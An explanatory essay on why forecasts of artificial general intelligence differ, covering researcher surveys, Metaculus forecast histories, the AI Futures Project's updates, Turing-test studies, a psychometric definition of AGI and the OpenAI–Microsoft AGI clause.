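# Why arguments over AGI timelines persist, and why benchmarks do not settle them

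## What people disagree about when they disagree about AGI timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it does nothing else. A system that did the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a research chemist as well as they do would come close or qualify, depending on the definition. In *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Hastings-Woodhouse quotes the definition of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

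A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People usually state it as a single year, which is usually their median date. Someone whose median is 2040 thinks there is an even chance of AGI by then. For a group, the median is the middle answer.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces the rise in MMLU scores. When the test appeared in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent, against about 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many later models scored in the high 80s. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the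 benchmark no longer separates them.

### A date stands for a distribution

A median date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Suppose two people both give a median of 2045. One expects a long series of engineering problems, all solvable, and puts the chance of AGI at 5 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2060. The other thinks present methods will either produce AGI soon or stall for a generation, and gives 35, 50 and 60 percent for the same years. Despite sharing a median, the second person thinks AGI is seven times as likely in the next five years as the first does.

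Hastings-Woodhouse reports that many people hold the stall-or-succeed view. They expect AGI either before 2030 or much later, because spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate. A $1 trillion computing cluster is probably near the limit of what the US economy could sustain. On this view, the yearly chance of AGI starts to fall if it hasn't arrived by 2030.

Surveys can capture the whole distribution if researchers ask respondents for it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Respondents to the timing questions each gave three years with a probability for each. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than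 human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

One could report that curve as "perhaps by 2027" or as "around 2047". Headlines tend to use the earlier date. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. A person can think so and still have a median estimate many years later.

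### The spread of views in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes from the small group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. Lee's Korean essay *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Forecast Be Scored?", 2026) examines a prediction by the investor Nathan Benaich in his annual *State of AI Report*. An article in R&D World collects statements by company leaders.

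| Who | When | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI on the market that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
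| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2030 |
| Nathan Benaich, in Lee | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, in R&D World | 2026 | AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though still unevenly | Within the next couple of years |
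| Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, in R&D World | 2026 | An AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars | Already here |

Some of these dates depend on conditions that are easily lost when the dates are repeated. The panel's median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2050 assuming it arrives by then. Multiplying 80 percent by 50 percent gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Under the same assumption, the expert's distribution reaches 75 percent in 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, since medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply. The question also asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which may take longer than building it.

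The automated coder is a milestone on the way to AGI. The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for AGI itself, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In an August 2026 update, the group wrote that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and clarified that they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from, for example, government intervention. A third member of the group, Brendan Halstead, gave an automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. The group's model had produced 70 and nearly 90 percent for those dates, which he thought too confident. His forecast is among the most aggressive available, but it still leaves a 20 percent chance that an automated coder has not arrived by January 2035.

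### Three disputes under one question

People who disagree about AGI timelines may disagree about what AGI is, when it will exist, or when it will change the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

Huang's claim depends heavily on how AGI is defined. He conceded that 100,000 of his app-building agents had zero chance of creating a company like Nvidia. Someone could accept everything he says about what such agents can do and still deny that AGI exists by the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. Lee notes that Benaich's report, by contrast, gives no standard for grading its forecast of "AGI 2027", although it grades its own predictions every year (two right, five partly right and three wrong in the latest round).

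Small differences of wording can also move a date by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since jobs consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. In a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked and revised, Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That misdescribes the survey, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction, or the survey may have made them more cautious by first asking about particular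 jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

Some researchers conclude that AGI is not a meaningful threshold because the abilities of today's systems are jagged, so that one may write code at an expert's level and fail at elementary physical reasoning. If abilities stay that uneven, there is no single point to put a date on. Sarma and colleagues answer that a strict definition, such as expert-level performance on *all* tasks, stays coherent however jagged the systems are. But jaggedness does make progress hard to measure, since a system ahead of people in 80 percent of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains. That weakens estimates like the one from Brockman, who calls himself "70 to 80% there". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is even the right goal for now, and his favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of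 proteins.

People disagree about when the capability will exist mainly because they disagree about whether present methods can produce it. Those who expect AGI soonest think that scaling up these methods will be enough. They point to scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve as developers add computing power and data, and see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the research group Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also points to a feedback loop in which models good at coding and research help to produce the next generation. Sarma and colleagues report that in January 2026 he expected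 models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years.

Others hold that AGI needs new ideas. According to Sarma and colleagues, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence by producing text one piece at a time, because they lack an internal model of how the world works, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. He proposes a different design that would learn abstract representations of the world by observing it. Marcus regards scaling laws as only empirical observations, like Moore's law on the density of computer chips, which eventually stopped holding. He expects models to keep failing on material unlike their training data, and favours hybrid systems with specialised parts.

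The labels "optimist" and "sceptic" don't describe this dispute well. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though he allowed that it could take much longer. Taken at face value, that estimate means the mid-2030s or sooner, well before the expert panel's 2050. He disagrees with Amodei about how to reach human-level AI at least as much as about when it will arrive.

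In October 2025, Marcus cited the disappointing releases of Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs that scaling was fading. A year later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and judged that most had predicted too little progress, especially those of superforecasters. He found company leaders a little too optimistic. Todd has argued since March 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, so he is assessing his own side's forecasts, though he counts his own among those that were too slow. His comparison is evidence against the claim that scaling had already run its course. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun's claim, because both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether the gains will carry over to tasks unlike anything in training.

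Another group accepts that the capability may come soon but expects its economic effects to be slow. Sarma and colleagues associate this position with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. After factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector, and AI has to get through regulators, liability rules and the slow reorganisation of firms. Opponents reply that software spreads over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and that a capable enough system could help remove the obstacles to its own adoption. However, the number of users is weak evidence of how deeply firms have changed their work, and nobody has yet observed a system that capable.

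### Disagreement with the definition held fixed

Sarma and colleagues say that large disagreement remains even among people who have similar training, work in the same organisations, and share the same definitions and information. This would mean that confusion over terms is not the only cause. Their summary cites no study for the claim, so the support has to come from elsewhere.

There is good evidence on the role of definitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) put identical questions to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. About half the variation in the answers came from uncertainty within each person's own forecast, and about half from differences between people's forecasts. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Sarma and colleagues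 add that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

Some of the gap between forecasts comes from how the question is asked rather than from different opinions about AI. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how likely a milestone was by given years, and asked the other half in which year it would reach given probabilities. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17.

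There is less evidence on shared information. METR (2025), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, wrote that significant disagreement remains over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. It ran a pilot survey of 18 people with the Forecasting Research Institute to find where that disagreement lies. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Kokotajlo and Lifland, colleagues who use the same model and the same data. In April 2026, their median forecasts for the automated coder were two years apart. According to the AI Futures Project, one of the main reasons is that Kokotajlo estimates the length of task AI can complete is doubling every 4 months, while Lifland, who gives slightly more weight to the chance that the recent fast trend will slow, estimates every 4.5 months.

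## How predicted dates for AGI have moved since the 1950s

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost 30 years after their deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that researchers would solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985. Minsky's is vaguer, but it probably passed by the late 1990s.

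In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research kept repeating a pattern of quick success on simple versions of a task followed by a stall. Programs of the time searched through possibilities, and the number of these grows very quickly as a problem becomes more realistic. He thought people notice what matters without going through the alternatives. He compared the field's early results to climbing a tree and reporting progress towards the moon. Dreyfus was right that Simon's dates were far too early, though he gave no date of his own that could be proved wrong. He also underrated what search could do. He had mocked the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 he lost a game to one called Mac Hack.

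### What 95 published predictions had in common

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, which the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

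More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Experts and non-experts gave similar answers, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come. Armstrong and Sotala argued that this should be expected, because people become expert forecasters by getting quick feedback, and nobody forecasting AGI gets any. Alternatively, non-experts may have given similar answers because they had read the experts and repeated their dates.

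The collection contains only predictions that people chose to make in public, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make one. Recording "some time between 2020 and 2060" as 2040 also discards the forecaster's uncertainty. Although the 15-to-25-year cluster is large, most of the 95 predictions fall outside it.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking researchers who might never have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, which they describe in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050.

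The longest survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the four rounds and their sample sizes. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives all four dates for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last column shows when respondents expected an even chance that machines could do every occupation.

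| Fieldwork | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | Years ahead | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | About 2116 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues describe the 2023 date for tasks as 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which would make the 2022 date 2060 rather than 2059. The 2016 figure for occupations comes from the median answer of 100 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The later dates come from averaged curves, so they are only loosely comparable with the 2016 figure.

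The predicted time until AGI, measured by the question about tasks, shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years are elapsed time, and the other 19 come from a change in the answers, nearly all of it after the summer of 2022. In the first six years the predicted date moved only two years earlier, even though 65 percent of the 2016 respondents had said that progress was faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. The date moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

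Individual researchers did not necessarily change their minds by 12 years, because the surveys do not follow the same people and the population surveyed has also changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the first two rounds invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The December 2024 round invited authors from six venues and went to 19,874 addresses. Of the 2,052 people who replied, 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less there. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the true median for the field is earlier than 2042.

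AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers, so the predicted date does not reflect any system released in 2025 or 2026.

Averaging also adds uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that a survey's headline date depends on how researchers fit and combine the individual curves. If half the respondents were sure that AGI would arrive by 2035 and half were sure it would not arrive before 2080, the averaged curve would stay at 50 percent for 45 years, and one extra respondent could move the median date from one end of that stretch to the other. Real answers are less divided, but wherever the curve is shallow, a small change in opinion produces a large change in the date. Between its 10 and 50 percent points, the 2023 curve rose by about 2 percentage points a year. At that slope, the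 five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 corresponds to a change of about 10 percentage points in probability.

The wording of the question affects the predicted date far more. In the 2024 round, the date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and either could be quoted as the researchers' view of AGI. That 56-year gap is about three times as large as the change in the date for tasks over eight years of AI progress. The direction of change since 2022 is safer to rely on, because both dates have moved earlier in each round. The gap has also narrowed, from 105 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

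Including earlier surveys makes the trend less clear. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey in 2012 and 2013 gave an earlier date than AI Impacts respondents did in 2016 or 2022. But they were predicting an easier milestone, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and some of them had attended conferences devoted to AGI. A chart that starts in 2016 shows predicted dates moving steadily closer, but adding the 2012 survey without adjusting for these differences would show them moving further away first.

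### Forecasts on Metaculus

Volunteers on the website Metaculus can revise their forecasts at any time, so the site records changes that happen between surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on its AGI questions have gone from 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require a robot to do physical tasks. Metaculus opened its question on "weakly general AI" in 2020, and 50 years from then would be 2070.

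Most of that fall came before the end of 2024. In Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters predict when a single system will pass a fixed list of tests, a lower bar than AGI as most people define it. Archived copies of the page show past forecasts. The first row has no reliable date, but it has fewer forecasters than the second, so it is probably older.

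| Copy of the page | Forecasters | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | 1,516 | November 2027 | December 2025 – June 2032 |
| 30 December 2024 | 1,581 | October 2026 | September 2025 – May 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | May 2027 | December 2025 – May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | April 2027 | January 2026 – June 2030 |

Between December 2024 and 26 July 2026, the median moved 22 months later, to August 2028. Yet by Todd's scoring, AI improved faster during that period than most forecasters had expected.

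A median forecast can move later without forecasters becoming more pessimistic, simply because time passes and the milestone has not arrived. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters together gave the milestone a 25 percent chance of arriving before 9 January 2026 and a 50 percent chance of arriving before 19 April 2027. It had not arrived by late July 2026, which ruled out dates that held roughly a third of the probability. Removing those dates and scaling up the rest in proportion moves the median to 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so forecasters moved their date back by less than the milestone's absence alone called for, and other news from that year seems to have made them a little more optimistic. The calculation is rough because it uses only three points on the forecast curve and some of the forecasters were new.

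The median forecast for Metaculus's harder question, on the "first general AI system", has barely changed. It was July 2032 in an older copy of the Metaculus page, and as of July 2026 it was October 2032.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because several independent methods show it. But the methods are not fully independent. The background text to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* cites an earlier survey to inform the site's forecasters, and everyone involved has seen the same product releases. If surveyed researchers and volunteer forecasters have both overreacted to ChatGPT, their dates could agree and still be too early.

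### The saying that AGI is always 20 years away

If AGI were always 20 years away, as the saying goes, the expected date would move one year later every year. Simon's 1965 forecast fits the saying exactly, and the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala found fits it fairly well. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit it. Their respondents put AGI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024, so their estimate was near 20 years only briefly. Between 2016 and 2022, the date they expected stayed near 2060.

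The saying probably survives because people remember bold public predictions and forget survey medians. The Metaculus median date for weakly general AI fits the saying best, since it was a little under two years away in December 2024 and a little over two years away in July 2026.

Past failed predictions are a reason to doubt that anyone can date AGI accurately. They are a weaker reason to expect AGI late, since forecasters can also underestimate the pace of progress, as most did in Todd's comparison. He adds that someone who expected company leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. But that record covers short-range predictions about AI, and even the best of these are little help in dating a milestone decades away.

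### Whether forecasters have moved closer together

Some predicted dates have moved earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published for the AI Futures Project in August 2026, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, gave a 50 percent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this likely to happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

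The main cause was a single report by METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, so large an effect by November had less than a 4 percent chance. That is a good reason to revise the model. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the revision. METR also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors.

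Others who read the same report revised their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thinks many of those revising their dates should have done so months earlier, because the AI companies had already described how fast they were moving.

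Among the larger crowd on Metaculus, whether the spread of forecasts has narrowed depends on how one measures it. The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI covered about six and a half years in the oldest Metaculus copy, three years and eight months in December 2024, and almost four and a half years in August 2025, so in years the spread narrowed and then widened slightly. The ratio between the late and early ends, however, grew sharply between December 2024 and August 2025. In December 2024, the early end was 8 months away and the late end 52 months away, a ratio of about six to one. By August 2025, they were about 4 and 57 months away, a ratio of about 13 to one. The early end had little room left to move closer, and the late end had moved later. These ranges combine each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters, so they cannot show which of the two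 changed.

Forecasts still differ widely between groups. Lifland and colleagues now give between a 35 and a 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050 for AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work. Differing definitions don't explain this gap, because the group with the earlier date is predicting the more capable AI. The gap may narrow when the institute's experts next answer, since they gave their dates half a year before METR's report.

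A small poll from October 2026 found the same range of opinion among researchers who had all received a single definition of AGI. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had published on AI about a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said that such a system already exists, 43.7 percent expected it within five years, and 3.9 percent said that nobody can build one. Thus 66 percent thought that AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, but 52.4 percent said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have held both views.

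## Why no test has been accepted as proof of AGI

The researchers in the Cybernews poll all received the same definition of AGI but still disagreed about whether AGI exists. The definition referred to a wide range of intellectual tasks, but it left open which tasks count, how many a system must pass and who checks. To turn a definition like this into a test, someone has to settle on one meaning, pick observable tasks, set a pass mark and name a judge. Each choice leaves out part of the original idea, and anyone who cared most about that part can reject the result.

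Definitions of AGI differ widely. Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, lists several. OpenAI's definition concerns economically valuable work, while François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, wants a system that efficiently learns skills outside its training data. A system trained separately for every profitable job might meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's. Other definitions require consciousness or a likeness to the human brain. *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, excludes these requirements because scientists do not agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine. Excluding them makes testing possible, but people who consider inner understanding essential to intelligence will object to the omission.

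Nobody can test "most cognitive tasks", so testers use a sample. It has to be small enough to run and clear enough to grade, which favours problems with short, definite answers, and developers can train their systems on similar material. Setting a pass mark is also hard because "human level" could mean an average adult or a leading expert. The DeepMind researchers avoided a single pass mark by proposing six levels, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. A scale describes a system better than a yes or no does, but a forecast question or a contract still needs a pass mark and someone to judge whether a system has met it. That judge may be easy to fool or may have money at stake.

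### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. He considered the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" (quoted in Porcino, *Reading Turing in 2026*, 2026). In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. He also expected that by then people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

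Others later treated Turing's figure of 70 percent correct identifications as a pass mark. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, because it had fooled a third of the judges while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, set a higher standard. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The results cover 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to message a person and an AI system side by side, and then said which was the human. An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the AI system as the human half the time.

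| System | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Adopt a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Adopt a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention, and its low score suggests that most of them were. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

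The persona also shows why the result settled so little. Jones and Bergen told the model to play a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and does not know much about the world. GPT-4.5 succeeded twice as often with these instructions as without them. The instructions cannot have made the model more intelligent, so the pass rate must depend heavily on something other than intelligence. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent, and a witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable signs that the witness was human.

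Jones and Bergen reject the objection that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks. In every game it had to seem more human than an actual person, and they regard its ability to change its behaviour easily on request as part of its flexibility. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate people in short conversations, but it does not show that imitation measures general intelligence, and they do not claim that it does.

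*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports the same outcome for a later test in Finnish. Judges identified the human correctly in 17 of 36 games, wrongly in 16, and were undecided in three. The model met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right considerably more often than wrong.

A model that passed might fail the same test if the games were longer, the interrogators were experts, or correct answers earned cash prizes. Critics of present AI mostly do not dispute the pass. Gary Marcus told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that language models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test". He takes this as evidence that they can fool people.

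### Metaculus and its four criteria

Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI" combines several tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises its four criteria. Metaculus resolves the question only when one system meets all four. Nobody officially rules on whether each has been met, so the right-hand column below is an informal reading.

| Criterion | Status |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges take the human for the machine | Arguably met, in short games |
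| Score at least 90% on a Winograd-type test, where people also score 90% or more | Probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Score met, training conditions hard to check |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | No widely accepted demonstration by a general-purpose system |

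A Winograd question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that "it" means the trophy. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, the test's designers meant it to defeat programs that rely on statistics from large amounts of text, but such programs did far better than expected. GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on a large version of the test in 2023, so its successors are probably above the 90 percent line. A pass was supposed to show that a program understands the sentence, but few people now think it shows that.

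A score of 600 on the SAT put a student at the 75th percentile in 2016, and GPT-4 scored 700. But the Metaculus rules also require that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Outsiders would find this almost impossible to verify, because companies train their models on much of the public internet and seldom publish the details.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the conversation test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the machine fail. Less than two years later, interrogators took the human for the machine in most games with GPT-4.5. Whether this counts depends on what "reliably" means and how long the conversation should last. The Loebner contest last ran in 2019, so nobody can settle the point by entering a model.

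That leaves the video game and a rule that the system must be "unified". Metaculus explains that the system should be able to discuss its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or describe its progress while it plays, so a developer cannot meet the rule by combining four specialised programs. In the comments on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader gave the game and this rule as reasons for betting that it would not happen.

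The Metaculus question can resolve only after a direct demonstration. Somebody has to run a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from the 1980s, record the hours of play and publish the result, and an AI company has little to gain from doing so. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games, so a leading model may already be able to pass the *Montezuma's Revenge* task. The question could therefore stay open for some time after a system is able to meet its criteria. Even a clear pass would not settle the larger argument over AGI, because Metaculus describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person and set a separate, harder question for full AGI.

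### Scoring a profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the tests that psychologists give to people. Its 33 authors, who include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Marcus, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to go together. Each of ten broad abilities makes up 10 percent of the score, and only a total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

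| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

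In the profile, GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories (learning from recent experience and keeping what it learned). A single exam would hide this gap. People who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, so a few tests can indicate a good deal about the rest. The two columns suggest that this inference is unreliable for AI systems.

Adding up the scores can hide a severe weakness. A system with full marks in everything except memory storage would score 90 percent, although a person who could not form new memories would need constant care. The total also depends on the choice to weight the ten scores equally and add them. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, would give both models zero because each has a zero in at least one area. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the worst of this by requiring 100 percent, but people quote the total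 as if 57 percent meant that 57 percent of the work was done.

"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves specialised job skills and physical abilities out of its score. Its standard is human-level AI, which it distinguishes from "economy-level" AI, and it says that the score does not directly predict automation. Someone who defines AGI by the work it can do could accept every number in the paper's table and still think the score measures something other than AGI.

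The framework has no official examiner. It describes tasks, gives examples, and lets anyone assess a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train systems for the test, but two careful graders could reach different totals. This approach also makes updates slow. Systems have improved a great deal since GPT-5, yet *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published a year earlier.

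### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a large amount of money depended on whether AGI existed. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which began in 2019, gave it rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's board could end those rights by declaring on its own that AGI had arrived. TechRadar calls the clause a rather vague trigger. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

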